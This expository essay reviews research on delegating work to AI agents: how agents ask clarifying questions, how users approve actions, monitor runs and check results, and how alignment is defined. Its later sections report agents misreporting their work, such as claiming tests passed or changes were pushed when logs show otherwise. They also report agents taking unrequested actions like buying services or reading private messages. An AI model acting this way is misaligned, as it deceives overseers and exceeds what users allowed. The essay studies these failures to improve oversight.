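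Finding the cause of a failure requires changing something and seeing whether the failure goes away. Kim, Wu and Kim (2026) point out in *SWE-WhatIf* that a researcher can't do this just by sending a log's messages to another agent, because each message responds to what the original agent did. For example, "You committed that too early" makes no sense to an agent that hasn't committed anything. They therefore built a simulated user that adapts its replies to the new agent. Even with access to the original conversation, the simulated user's next reply scored an average of only 53.2 out of 100 for similarity to the real user's.

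## Getting the user's intent into the instruction

In the session logs, programmers often stated a requirement for the first time while correcting their agent. They might have conveyed it sooner by writing a fuller instruction, keeping a file of standing instructions, answering the agent's questions or agreeing on a plan. They might also have themselves done the part that was hard to describe. Each of these narrows the gulf of execution but takes some of the time that delegation was supposed to save.

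### Saying more at the start

In *Ambig-SWE*, Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025) measured how much the details of a request matter. They took 500 bug reports and similar requests from a coding benchmark and had a language model shorten each to a vague summary. Agents worked from the full report, from the summary alone, or from the summary with a simulated user who could answer questions about the missing details. All six models solved the most problems with the full report and the fewest with only the summary. When they could ask questions, Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of its full-report performance and Llama 3.1 70B reached 54%. The summaries lacked the code snippets and error messages that people tend to include even in incomplete reports, so the experiment may exaggerate how much ordinary omissions reduce performance.

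Fang, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *ClarifyCodeBench* that models did slightly worse when they received details through follow-up questions and answers than when the original request contained them. A user who already knows which details matter does best to include them from the start.

Often, though, the user doesn't know. In *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) examined 100 sessions from *SWE-chat* and found that 56% of first instructions left out a requirement that later proved necessary. Their main example is a shop whose checkout keeps timing out. The owner asks for a module that retries the payment, not knowing that the first attempt has usually gone through and only the reply has been lost. An agent that follows this request exactly will charge customers twice, although it could have found the problem in the request logs.

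Liu and colleagues built 64 tasks of this kind, each with five requirements. The first instruction never covered more than two of them, and in 39% of the tasks it covered none. An agent could work out the missing requirements from the project's code and records. Eight leading models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, had success rates 53 to 67 percentage points lower with these instructions than with full specifications.

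This result doesn't fit the working definition of an interface problem well. Many of the failures go away when the instruction is complete, so they seem to be interface problems. But no interface could have elicited the missing requirement from an owner who didn't know about it. Somebody had to look at the logs, and the agent was better placed to do that.

### Writing some instructions once

Some details matter in every task. Coding agents such as Claude Code can read a file of standing instructions at the start of each session, so a programmer can write "never delete a branch that contains unmerged work" once instead of in every request. If the line takes a minute to write and applies to 30 later requests, the programmer spends an average of two seconds per request writing it.

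The experiment by Liu and colleagues gives such files some indirect support. In the system prompt, which the model receives along with the user's request, they told agents to treat the request as evidence of what the task required and to inspect the project for the rest. Agents scored 16 to 34 points higher with this instruction than when told to treat the request as complete, but still lower than with the full specification. Few users would tell an agent to infer nothing, so the gain over an ordinary prompt may be smaller.

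Standing instructions can also do harm. Yang and colleagues found that GPT-4o followed each requirement less reliably when a prompt contained many of them. A rule that suits one task also may not suit the next. "Remove contacts who have been inactive for a year" might be fine for a list of people who once bought concert tickets, but not for a list of paid-up members. A file is probably better suited to limits that hold in nearly every task than to preferences that depend on the circumstances.

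### When a question is worth its cost

If the instruction leaves something open, the agent can guess, ask or do nothing. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) proposed choosing among these by expected utility, the value of each possible outcome weighted by its probability. Its example was LookOut, a program that read the email a user had just opened in Microsoft Outlook and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule something. Depending on the estimate, LookOut did nothing, asked the user, or filled in an appointment without asking.

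Horvitz assigned a separate utility to each combination of what the system does and what the user wants. A simplified version needs only four quantities:

- p, the probability that the user wants the action;
- G, the gain if the agent does it and the user wanted it;
- L, the loss if the agent does it and the user didn't want it;
- c, the cost of asking.

Let doing nothing have a value of zero. Acting without asking then has an expected value of pG − (1 − p)L. If the agent asks, the user says yes with probability p and the agent acts, and otherwise it leaves things alone, so asking is worth pG − c. Acting is better when

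pG − (1 − p)L > pG − c.

The pG terms cancel, leaving (1 − p)L < c, or

p > 1 − c/L.

The user gets the gain whether the agent asks or guesses, so it doesn't affect the choice. Asking is better when the expected loss from a wrong guess is greater than the burden of the question.

Suppose a question takes half a minute of the choral society secretary's time, so c = 0.5. If the agent leaves somebody off this week's newsletter, she can forward it in two minutes, so L = 2 and the threshold is 1 − 0.5/2 = 0.75. If it permanently deletes a contact whose details take 50 minutes to track down, the threshold is 1 − 0.5/50 = 0.99. An agent that is 90% sure should go ahead in the first case, where its expected loss is 0.2 minutes, but ask in the second, where the expected loss is five minutes.

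Asking is better than doing nothing only when pG > c, so if the action would save the secretary five minutes, p has to be above 0.1. Below that, the agent would be bothering her about something she almost certainly doesn't want.

The agent can sometimes avoid the question by making a mistake less harmful. If it archives the contact and the secretary can restore it in two minutes, the threshold falls from 0.99 to 0.75. Horvitz similarly recommended that a system in doubt should do less but do it correctly. When LookOut couldn't determine which day an email referred to, it opened the calendar at the most likely week and let the user choose the day.

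The simplified rule assumes that the user knows the answer, which the shop owner with the payment problem didn't. It also assumes that the agent's estimate of p is accurate. If an agent is 99.5% confident but right only 90% of the time, it will delete contacts without asking and lose an average of five minutes to save half a minute. Finally, c varies. Horvitz noted that an interruption is more disruptive when the user is concentrating on something else, and LookOut learned how long people liked to read a message before being offered help.

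*Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) gives present-day agents a related instruction, which is to rate their uncertainty about the request from 0 to 1 before each action and ask for clarification whenever the rating reaches a set threshold. The rating covers how much the request leaves open, but not how much damage a wrong guess would do. A designer following Horvitz would set a lower threshold for deleting a contact than for choosing a font. Agents may not make that adjustment themselves, since those Ji and colleagues tested acted about as often when a mistake could spread as when it couldn't.

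### Whether agents ask

Early work on agents treated asking the user questions as a separate stage before the task. *Tell Me More!* (Qian, He and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a request for the best yoga class "in my city", which specifies neither the city nor what makes a class good. Qian and colleagues trained a small model to question the user first and then pass a clearer task to the agent. The model judged whether a task was vague with over 85% accuracy and recovered over 70% of the most important missing details. However, a model that asks all its questions before the agent starts can't ask about problems the agent discovers later.

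In *HumanAgencyBench*, Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025) tested whether chatbots ask questions without a separate stage for doing so. A language model wrote 500 requests that each lacked crucial information, and another model scored the replies of 25 chatbots on a ten-point scale. A reply lost four points, for instance, if its questions missed the most important unknown. The average score was 24.2%, and 12 of the older models scored below 10%. Four of the newest models at the time, including GPT-5 and Claude 4.1 Opus, scored between 62.2% and 81.4%.

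Every request in that test lacked something, so a chatbot couldn't lose points for questioning a clear one. The scores therefore show willingness to ask more than judgement about when to ask. They could also be fragile, since Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score of 66.9% fell after almost any addition to the request, even a line telling it to be a helpful assistant. A standing instruction file could conceivably have the same effect on some models.

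For *ClarifyCodeBench*, Fang and colleagues deleted one to three necessary details from each of 419 programming problems. One shortened problem asks for "the square of A + B", which could mean (A + B)² or A² + B. At each turn, the model had to ask one question or submit its code, and it received an answer only if the question concerned a deleted detail. The problems needed an average of 1.65 questions, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked 0.29 and GPT-5, with extended reasoning, asked 0.70. Gemini 2.5 Flash asked 2.22, but many of its questions didn't concern a deleted detail. GPT-5 solved 41.1% of the shortened problems, compared with 52.5% when it had the full text. When two details were missing, the best model asked about both only 8% of the time.

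These models had no project to explore. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) gave agents 300 coding and database tasks. Each task had three to five missing, ambiguous or contradictory details, which the agents could resolve only by asking a simulated colleague. One database question, for example, used the phrase "quick pit stops" without defining "quick". Claude Opus 4.6 solved 90.7% of the database tasks within three attempts when it had all the information, but 39.3% when it had to decide what to ask. On the coding tasks, its rate fell from 69.1% to 9.4%.

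The drop is so steep partly because an agent must fill every gap to pass. Opus 4.6 asked about 61.2% of the gaps in the database tasks. If it had a 61.2% chance of asking about each of four gaps, independently of the others, it would ask about all four in only 14% of attempts. It could therefore ask about most gaps and still have a low pass rate. GPT-5.3-Codex, by contrast, asked too little, raising only 14.0% of the gaps. Opus 4.6 sometimes submitted its work even after recognising in its reasoning that it was stuck.

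Newer models do far better. On the benchmark's current ranking, Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Claude Opus 4.6 scores 38.3, while Claude Fable 5.2 scores 77.3 and the leader, Muse Wonder 1.0, scores 79.7. These scores don't match those in the paper, so they are best compared only with one another. They suggest that agents fail to ask much less often than they did in April 2026, at least when their instructions say that a knowledgeable person is available.

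Trinh and colleagues also trained a smaller model to choose its questions, rewarding it for each one that addressed a real gap and penalising it for irrelevant or repeated ones. The model then asked better questions and completed more tasks, and training on database work also helped with coding. Its tool for asking questions hadn't changed, so adding an "ask the user" button to an interface isn't enough if the model doesn't recognise when to use it.

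### When the answer still helps

An answer can arrive too late to help the agent. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) removed a piece of information from each of 84 task descriptions and supplied it at different points in the agent's work. The results below come from one set of tasks involving online tools and show how often at least one of three attempts succeeded.

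| When the agent got the missing information | Goal missing | Input missing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| From the start | 80% | 57% |
| 10% of the way through | 78% | 46% |
| 30% | 50% | 36% |
| 50% | 44% | 36% |
| 70% | 39% | 32% |
| 90% | 39% | 25% |
| Never | 40% | 33% |

An unclear deliverable is an example of a missing goal, and an unspecified data source is an example of a missing input. Learning the goal was nearly as useful 10% of the way through the task as at the start, but most of the benefit had gone by 30%. An agent that has spent 30 steps on a report by calendar quarters has wasted that work if the user meant financial quarters. A late question burdens the user as much as an early one but prevents less wasted work.

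The percentages for inputs fall more gradually, possibly because agents can find some inputs by exploring. Near the end, agents that got an answer seemed to do worse than agents that got none, although each column is based on fairly few tasks. Information about constraints kept more of its value. In a set of coding tasks, agents that learned of a constraint 90% of the way through succeeded 68% of the time, compared with 56% for agents that never learned of it.

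Gulati and colleagues then let three models decide when to ask for clarification, in 100 sessions each. GPT-5.2 asked at least once in 52% of sessions, and its first question came 43% of the way through on average. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, about halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. They call GPT-5.2 an "over-clarifier". That seems harsh, because every task was missing some information, though an agent could sometimes succeed without it. Timing was a clearer problem, because GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually asked about goals after the answer had lost most of its value.

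But agents can't ask everything before they begin. Trinh and colleagues found that Opus 4.6 raised 61% of the gaps in the database tasks when it could explore the database, but only 11% when it had only the task description. This suggests that an agent should settle the goal first, explore without changing anything, and then ask about what it finds.

### Agreeing on a plan

A plan agreed before work starts, sometimes called co-planning, can cover many small decisions at once. Suppose an agent faces 20 decisions, is 98% sure about each, and would cost the user two minutes with each mistake. With c = 0.5, none of the decisions is worth a question. Together, though, they have an expected cost of 20 × 0.02 × 2 = 0.8 minutes. A plan that the user can read in half a minute would be worth showing if it let them catch every mistake, but one that takes a full minute would not. (These numbers are invented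 too.)

A user is more likely to catch a mistake if the plan is specific. The choral society's secretary would probably approve "1. Clean up the list. 2. Send the newsletter." If the first step instead read "Delete these 63 contacts, who haven't opened an email in a year" and listed their names, she might notice the elderly alto among them.

He, Demartini and Gadiraju found a similar limit in a study of everyday tasks, in which people could inspect an agent's plan and intervene as the agent carried it out. *Delegating or Doing?* (Dizon, Sta. Maria and colleagues, 2026) summarises the study as finding that agents succeeded when the plan was good and the user stayed involved, but that a plan that only looked plausible easily damaged trust.

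Plans also can't supply a requirement that neither side has noticed. In tests by Liu and colleagues, a plan mode, in which the agent plans before it starts work, didn't make up for the incomplete instructions. The shop owner would presumably have approved a plan to "add a payment retry", since that was the original request. The plan would have helped only if the agent had first read the logs and written in the plan that most timed-out customers had already paid. In the failed runs, agents often never opened the record that held the evidence they needed, or saw the evidence and didn't use it. Those failures come mainly from how the model investigates the task, so a better screen for approving plans wouldn't fix them. A plan also does little good if users approve whatever they see.

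### Doing part of the task by hand

The secretary could also tick the names to remove, which saves her from putting her rule into words, and leave the agent to merge duplicates and send the newsletter. Direct manipulation suits this kind of choice, while the agent is better at applying a description to hundreds of entries.

In the 1990s, researchers tended to treat delegation and direct control as rival approaches. In a 1997 debate, Pattie Maes favoured agents that take over some of the user's work, while Ben Shneiderman favoured interfaces that users control directly. Horvitz wanted to combine the two, and warned against building complicated reasoning systems to make up for badly designed interfaces. His LookOut system filled in an appointment, which the user could then correct by hand. The argument about control remains, but agents of that period often had to guess what users wanted by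 watching them, whereas today's usually receive an explicit request.

Dizon and colleagues compared the approaches by having 73 undergraduates manage posts, users and permissions on a website. One group used only the graphical interface. A second also had a chat assistant that could do the tasks. A third had both and was told to rely on the assistant as much as possible. Everyone did the same 16 tasks in the same order.

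| Average per task | Interface only | Free choice | Told to prefer the assistant |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Time | 48.2 seconds | 51.9 seconds | 46.6 seconds |
| Clicks | 10.0 | 8.1 | 5.7 |
| Pages opened | 2.1 | 1.9 | 1.6 |

The assistant reduced clicking, but the study found no significant difference in the time taken (p = 0.77). That doesn't prove the approaches are equally fast. The students with access to the assistant sent it only about one message for every three tasks, so even those told to prefer it seem to have done much of the work by hand. The tasks were also short and fairly explicit, so an agent had little opportunity to save time or misunderstand the request. A job that takes several hours could easily give a different result.

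Differences between people accounted for about half of the variation in how much they used the assistant. Dizon and colleagues found no clear sign that people avoided the assistant for riskier operations. People sent slightly more messages about deleting things than about updating them, though the differences between types of operation could have been due to chance. Message counts also can't show whether people worded deletions more carefully.

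Some users delegated a lot and others hardly at all, so the results don't settle the debate between Maes and Shneiderman. The results support keeping both routes available, as Dizon and colleagues recommend. They also give designers a reason to add previews and confirmations to the agent's route, because users may not switch to the manual one when a mistake would be serious. The study didn't measure how often the assistant did something its user hadn't wanted, so it can't show which route conveys intent better.

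### Does all this hand the work back?

People delegate to avoid work, and writing a long prompt and then answering five questions can feel like another form of the job. Some newcomers in Shome and colleagues' study found giving instructions tiring. Sturgeon and colleagues accept that an experienced user may know a request is ambiguous and still prefer the model's best guess to a delay. Trinh and colleagues point out that using an agent that asked 50 questions per task would be slower than doing the work by hand.

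The rule for asking already includes this objection as c. Under the rule, the agent doesn't ask when a wrong guess would do little harm, which is probably the case for most decisions in an ordinary task. An impatient user effectively has a higher c. At c = 1, the threshold for the two-minute mistake falls from 0.75 to 0.5, while the threshold for the 50-minute mistake falls only from 0.99 to 0.98. So even a user who dislikes questions has good reason to want one before the agent permanently deletes something.

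The agent can also find out more for itself. In the sessions Liu and colleagues examined, 52% of the useful requirements that users added later could have been inferred from the project. Vijayvargiya and colleagues saw agents ask where the relevant files were when they could have searched for them. Qwen 3 Coder sometimes asked, received the answer and then searched anyway.

*CONTRA* (2026) describes a method that searches broadly for questions to ask the user and then filters out the unnecessary ones. With a limit of five questions per task, it was better than three other methods at asking the important ones, on all four models tested. Confirming a proposed interpretation also takes a user less effort than answering an open question.

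Some of the work can't be delegated, though. Someone has to decide whether members who never open their emails stay on the list. If the agent doesn't ask, it will make that decision itself, and the secretary may have to deal with the result later, when the contacts are gone. But if she could remove the duplicates in five minutes and explaining them would take six, the objection is right, and she is better off doing that part herself.

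## Supervising the agent and checking its work

When an agent asks the choral society's secretary whether to delete contacts, the question protects them only if she reads it before clicking "Yes". The gulf of evaluation can open before an action, during the run or at the result, and she has fewer options at each stage. She can refuse the deletion before it starts, and may be able to stop it partway with some contacts left, but afterwards she can only find out who is missing.

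### Approving an action

Many coding agents ask for permission before they run a command. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approved 97% of these prompts. Careful users could have approved just as many, because most of the commands were probably harmless. To find out whether people were reading the prompts, somebody had to plant a command that they should refuse.

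Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, though nothing dangerous ran if the tester approved it. The testers stopped 143 of these commands, or 13.6%. An automated check stopped 937 of the same commands, or 89%.

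The check stopped 800 commands that a tester had approved, while testers stopped only six that the check had let through. If either could have vetoed a command, 943 would have been stopped in total. Adding testers to the check would have raised the rate by about half a percentage point.

Testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Each tester saw only one planted command, so the two figures come from different people and don't show that anyone became less careful. Habit or fatigue may explain the drop, but the testers who reached 50 prompts may also have been the ones who clicked fastest.

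The project was also artificial, so testers had nothing of their own to lose, and some may have assumed that a paid study wouldn't let them do any harm. A programmer responsible for a real customer database might check more carefully. Anthropic was also testing its own product, which it was about to make the default. The 13.6% figure is therefore a poor estimate of how people behave elsewhere, though only a very large distortion could reverse the 75-point gap. Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

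Users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code presented, but this is only weak evidence that people supervise plans much better than commands. Rejecting a plan is also an ordinary way to ask for a change, and nobody planted dangerous plans to see how many users would catch them. People may still supervise plans better, since plans come up less often and describe the work in terms closer to the user's goal.

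People can do much better than 13.6% in other conditions. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email and travel. Of the assistant's 18 actions, 11 were necessary for the assigned tasks and seven went beyond them, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages. Participants who decided whether to allow each action blocked 59.6% of those that went beyond the tasks.

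These participants saw only 18 prompts, all in plain language, and more than a third of the actions went beyond the task. They may also have approved some of the extra actions because they liked them. Thirty of the 34 people in this group let the assistant phone the airport to confirm the flight, but only seven let it announce publicly that they were travelling.

Yan had another 35 participants set rules in advance. They chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data. This group blocked only about 40% of the seven unrequested actions. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still had to make most of the decisions when prompted. Participants explicitly approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead.

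The rules cut the average number of prompts from 18 to about 11, but having fewer prompts didn't make people stricter. The reason is unclear, partly because the later recruits all went into the rules group instead of being randomly assigned.

### What the prompt shows

Even an attentive user can approve the wrong action if the approval prompt leaves out what matters. Suppose a user asks an agent to reconcile invoices and send the auditor only the summary totals. The agent later asks to send "report.csv" to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the agent is allowed to send files, but the prompt doesn't show that the agent built this file from the raw invoice rows instead of the totals.

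*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tested four approval screens on 80 volunteers, 20 per screen. Each volunteer made 12 decisions, and half of the requests broke the user's restrictions.

| Approval screen | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
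| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The details, the user's original restrictions and a log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, with their combined consequence stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Someone who refused every request would never approve an unsafe one, so approvals of legitimate requests matter too. These fell only slightly as the screens improved.

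Most of the reduction in unsafe approvals came from giving people more information. The last screen used only facts already in the log to state that the agent had built the attachment from raw invoice rows and that sending it would give it to the auditor. Like the gauge that shows how fast the water is rising, the screen shows users what they care about so they don't have to work it out. However, its advantage over the log is uncertain. Hossain and colleagues estimated that it reduced unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase.

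Careful decisions also take time. At 33 seconds each, 50 prompts would take almost 28 minutes. A detailed screen therefore makes most sense for a few serious actions, such as permanent deletions and messages to other people.

### An email sent without a preview

Users may want to approve an action even when the agent does it well. In *Assistant or Actor?*, the study of delegation regret, 20 computer science students completed five tasks with OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can handle files, send messages and run commands. They rated each task on scales from 1 to 5.

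| Task | Success | Trust | Wanted the agent to ask first |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Find a payment deadline in a folder | 4.80 | 3.90 | 2.85 |
| Write and send an email to a professor | 3.70 | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Compare three internship offers | 4.70 | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Plan a two-day schedule | 4.30 | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Check which coursework file to submit | 4.80 | 3.80 | 2.40 |

All 20 students were concerned that the agent had sent the email without confirmation, and 18 wanted a preview. One thought the agent "did a good job" with the email but found it risky to send it unchecked. The study concludes that students often tolerated imperfect output, but not unauthorised actions that were irreversible or visible to other people.

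The email task supports this only in part. It also received the lowest rating for success, so poorer output may explain some of the lost trust. The agent also didn't clearly lack permission to send the email, since the task was to draft *and send* one, and one student acknowledged telling it to do so. That student still wanted to review the text first, in case there was something to add or leave out. This fits Suchman's view of intentions better than an explanation based on permission alone, because people can discover what they want to say by reading a draft.

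It is also hard to tell which feature of the email caused the reaction. The email was both irreversible and visible to somebody else, and the study can't separate their effects. High stakes alone don't explain the reaction. Submitting the wrong coursework could lower a student's grade, and the study classed that task as irreversible too, but few students wanted the agent to ask first, probably because it only identified the file and left the submission to them. A milder reaction may require neither feature. In the schedule task, eight students were surprised that the agent had saved a file without telling them, although they could easily delete it and nobody else would see it.

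Users who want a prompt may still not read it carefully, as Anthropic's testers showed. *Assistant or Actor?* proposes separate permissions for different actions, so that an agent might always ask before sending an email but never before searching a folder. This would keep prompts rare only if users were willing to choose something other than "ask". Yan's participants mostly weren't, so designers would probably have to choose sensible defaults.

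### Watching the run

A user can step in many times while an agent works for 20 minutes, but only if they can tell what it is doing. In *Understanding User Experiences of Computer Use Agents* (2025), at least seven participants lost track of whether the agent was running, had hit an error, had stopped or was waiting for them, although participants generally watched closely. Another participant mistook a text description of a web page's structure for the agent's reasoning and gave a wrong account of what it had done. A clear status display would probably have helped the seven without any change to the model.

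Many users don't follow an agent's every step. In a survey for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), 30.8% of software practitioners reviewed an agent's changes step by step. How closely they watched depended on the risk and complexity of the task, their trust in the agent and how much time they had. Seeing the agent's reasoning helped only when they could keep up with it. The 17 developers interviewed for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) delegated fairly small tasks, so watching was optional and checking afterwards was easier. An agent that works all night will need to be watched, and its work will be harder to check afterwards.

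Another approach is to make the agent pause and wait after each step. *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* tested this in Microsoft Excel with eight people, using a prototype that also described each step and highlighted the cells it had changed. The researchers sorted the participants' difficulties into gulfs of execution and evaluation, then built an agent called PISTA to address them.

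| Gulf | Difficulty with the prototype | What PISTA adds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Evaluation | Explanations didn't cover why the agent chose one option over another | The user can ask follow-up questions about a step |
| Evaluation | Highlighting showed which cells had changed, but not the calculation behind them | The panel shows the formula, the cells it reads and the cells it fills |
| Execution | People couldn't predict how a correction would affect later steps, and couldn't undo it | A correction starts a new branch and leaves the original intact |
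| Envisioning | First requests left out assumptions and constraints | The user can edit a list of requirements that the agent has inferred |
| Envisioning | People didn't know what to question or what else to try | Each step comes with suggested questions and edits |

Pausing for every small operation would be tedious, so PISTA groups operations. It pauses when the agent changes data or calculations, or makes a decision that affects later steps. If one lookup formula fills 500 cells, the user can check the formula instead of 500 numbers.

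Sixteen people then did one financial task with PISTA and another with a version that lacked these features. They completed 53% of the subtasks with PISTA and 50% with the other version. On average, they found 2.12 problems with PISTA and 1.75 with the other version, counting some that the tool itself detected. With so few participants, differences this small could easily be due to chance.

PISTA had a clearer effect on understanding. When participants explained what the agent had done and why, they made an average of 4.38 relevant points with PISTA and 2.94 without it (p = 0.015). Their corrections were also shorter with PISTA, at 13 words instead of 28, because they could refer to a single step without restating the whole task.

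The study argues that meaningful oversight requires taking part in the work, and that better review afterwards isn't enough. Its comparison can't establish this, because PISTA added explanations, formulas and suggestions as well as pauses. People might have understood a finished spreadsheet equally well if it had come with the same explanations and formulas. Participants also trusted PISTA more, and one participant felt less need to check thoroughly. They still failed to complete almost half of the subtasks, so the results do little to justify the extra trust.

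### Checking the result

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) studied how well people check finished work. They gave 36 people with at least basic Python skills six short programming tasks to do with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a planted defect that the built-in tests didn't detect. Participants fixed 28 of the 71 planted defects for which the researchers had results. In 34 of the 43 cases where the defect remained, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5.

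Most had tried to check. In 65 of the 71 cases, participants did something beyond running the compulsory tests. In 23 cases, though, they did something generic, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to "check" its code. They examined a risk specific to the task in 40 cases and produced evidence of the defect in 35. They recognised the defect in 30 of those and fixed it in 26. (They fixed the other two defects by less targeted checking or by reading the code.)

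In one task, the agent's code had to keep a running total of a member's charges, but it ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Testing an ordinary charge wouldn't reveal the defect, so the participant had to think of testing a refund, for example by entering a charge and an equal refund and checking that the total was zero. Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that an interface could show which requirements the passing tests haven't covered, though they didn't test this.

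Seeing the agent fail made people more careful, but perhaps only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of the 24 silent defects that came right after a task with an obvious failure. When one successful task came in between, they fixed 1 of 11. Those 11 cases came from only six people, so this is weak evidence. If the pattern is real, people will tend to miss the errors of reliable agents, because most of those errors will come after a success.

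Users can also check how the agent arrived at its result. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar et al., 2026) reports three studies of how to display a web agent's trace, each with 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company. The first study used an ordinary list of steps with summaries. In one task, the agent had to calculate how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave the wrong answer. In six attempts, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it, but only three participants noticed.

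The second study compared three summaries of a finished task: a flowchart of the agent's actions, a written explanation with links to evidence, and a checklist of requirements with a list of the agent's assumptions. When the agent's answer was wrong, participants judged it correctly 39% of the time with the flowchart, 52% with the linked explanation and 65% with the checklist. The tasks differed between displays, so some displays may have had easier tasks. However, participants often said they had accepted a wrong answer because the process seemed reasonable. For example, a flowchart can show that an agent visited a ticket page without showing that it misread the price.

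For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues linked the checklist to the full trace and compared this display with the ordinary one. Participants judged 77% of the answers correctly with the new display and 73% with the ordinary one. They also caught errors faster, in about 230 seconds compared with 271. But when they missed an error, their average confidence was higher with the new display, at 4.82 out of 7 compared with 3.64. The researchers suspect that the green check marks beside completed requirements contributed to the higher confidence. All of these estimates are imprecise, but they give no reason to assume that faster checking is more accurate.

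Other displays have also made checking easier. *HANSEL* (2026) replaces a web agent's log with live views of the pages that support its answer. This reduced the material to review by 54.3%, and the 14 people who tried it checked answers more efficiently. In *From Watching to Steering* (2026), participants understood coding traces and located errors better with a visual display than with the agent's native log.

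The visual display's test was a multiple-choice question about each trace. *AgentGUI* (2026) similarly gave eight people 14 or 15 questions about each run. These tests measure how well people can find something once they know what to look for. In the aquarium study, by contrast, nobody asked participants where the youth price had come from.

### When the agent supplies the evidence

One participant in the first of those trace studies was ordering a pizza and added garlic puffs and fries. According to the log, the agent had put three items in the cart. The participant believed this, but the cart contained only two.

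The redesigned display would have repeated this mistake, because Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues wrote its annotations by hand from the agent's trace. If the trace wrongly marked a requirement as complete, the display did too. A live system that summarised the agent's account would do the same. A better layout can therefore make a false claim easier to read and perhaps to believe.

A simple calculation shows why a better layout isn't enough. Suppose an agent completes 90% of its tasks and always reports success when it does. Let q be the probability that it also reports success when it has failed. The probability that a reported success is false is then

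0.1q / (0.9 + 0.1q).

If q is 1, the result is 10%, which is what the user would have expected without reading the report. If q is 0.5, the result is about 5.3%, and if q is 0.1, it is about 1.1%. The 90% is an invented figure. Changing how the report looks doesn't change q. To learn more, the user needs evidence that doesn't depend on the agent's account.

One way to check an agent's report is to compare it with the log that the surrounding software records automatically. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* describes an agent that reported "All tests pass" when its log contained searches through the test files but no test run. Another agent reported that it had pushed its changes to a remote server, but its log contained no push command.

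Users could rarely have reconstructed what happened from the reports alone. A language model tried to infer the types of action in the log from each report, and scored an average of 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1. It did no better when the agent had followed its plan. About a third of the claims in the reports were about outcomes, such as a bug being fixed. These are harder to confirm from a log because the reader has to find both the action meant to produce the outcome and the action that tested it.

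Asking another model to compare the report with the log doesn't fully solve the problem. The researchers checked 99 of a model's verdicts by hand and judged 63 of the claims unsupported, but the model had accepted 37 of those 63. They therefore drew no conclusions from its estimate of how many claims lacked support. Simple matching rules couldn't settle any of the 99 claims, so the model may do better on easier ones, and a stronger model may do better on all of them.

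Users want independent confirmation of an agent's work. In *ReUseIt* (2025), a study of web agents, trust could collapse when an agent misreported its behaviour, and one participant wanted proof of what the agent said it had done. However, users lose trust only if they discover the false report, and a user who never discovers it has no reason to check more carefully next time.

The strongest evidence is often the thing the agent was supposed to change, such as the cart, the sent folder or the mailing list. *HANSEL* shows users the web pages themselves, and the screens that Hossain and colleagues tested drew on recorded events instead of the agent's own account. The choral society's mailing service could similarly compare the list before and after the agent's work and show the secretary the 63 missing names. This would work even if the agent had reported that it removed nobody. But it wouldn't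 show which of the 63 had paid their subscriptions unless the service also had the society's payment records.

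## What makes a failure an alignment problem

The choral society's secretary had the names of all 63 deleted contacts, but she still couldn't tell whether the agent had misunderstood her or had gone ahead knowing she might object. Many people would call only the second an alignment problem, but researchers and AI companies use different definitions. The definition they choose affects which failures they try to fix in the model and which they include in their counts of "misalignment".

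### What the agent is trying to do

Paul Christiano, who helped pioneer training AI models on human feedback, defines alignment by motive. He said in a 2021 interview on AXRP, a podcast about AI safety research, that a system is "intent aligned" if it is trying to do what we want it to do. His stereotypical bad case was a system that wants lots of paperclips when humanity wants to flourish.

An honest misunderstanding isn't misalignment in this sense. In another of Christiano's examples, an assistant buys apples because it believes its user likes them, but the user prefers oranges. The assistant is aligned because it is trying to do what the user wants. If the mailing-list agent believed the secretary wanted inactive contacts removed, it was aligned too. Knowing more about her would make it a better assistant without making it more aligned.

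The main reason to separate motive from competence is that failures of each need different remedies. An agent that is trying to help will make good use of a clearer instruction, but one with a different goal may use the same information to get around the user, and it becomes more dangerous as it becomes more capable.

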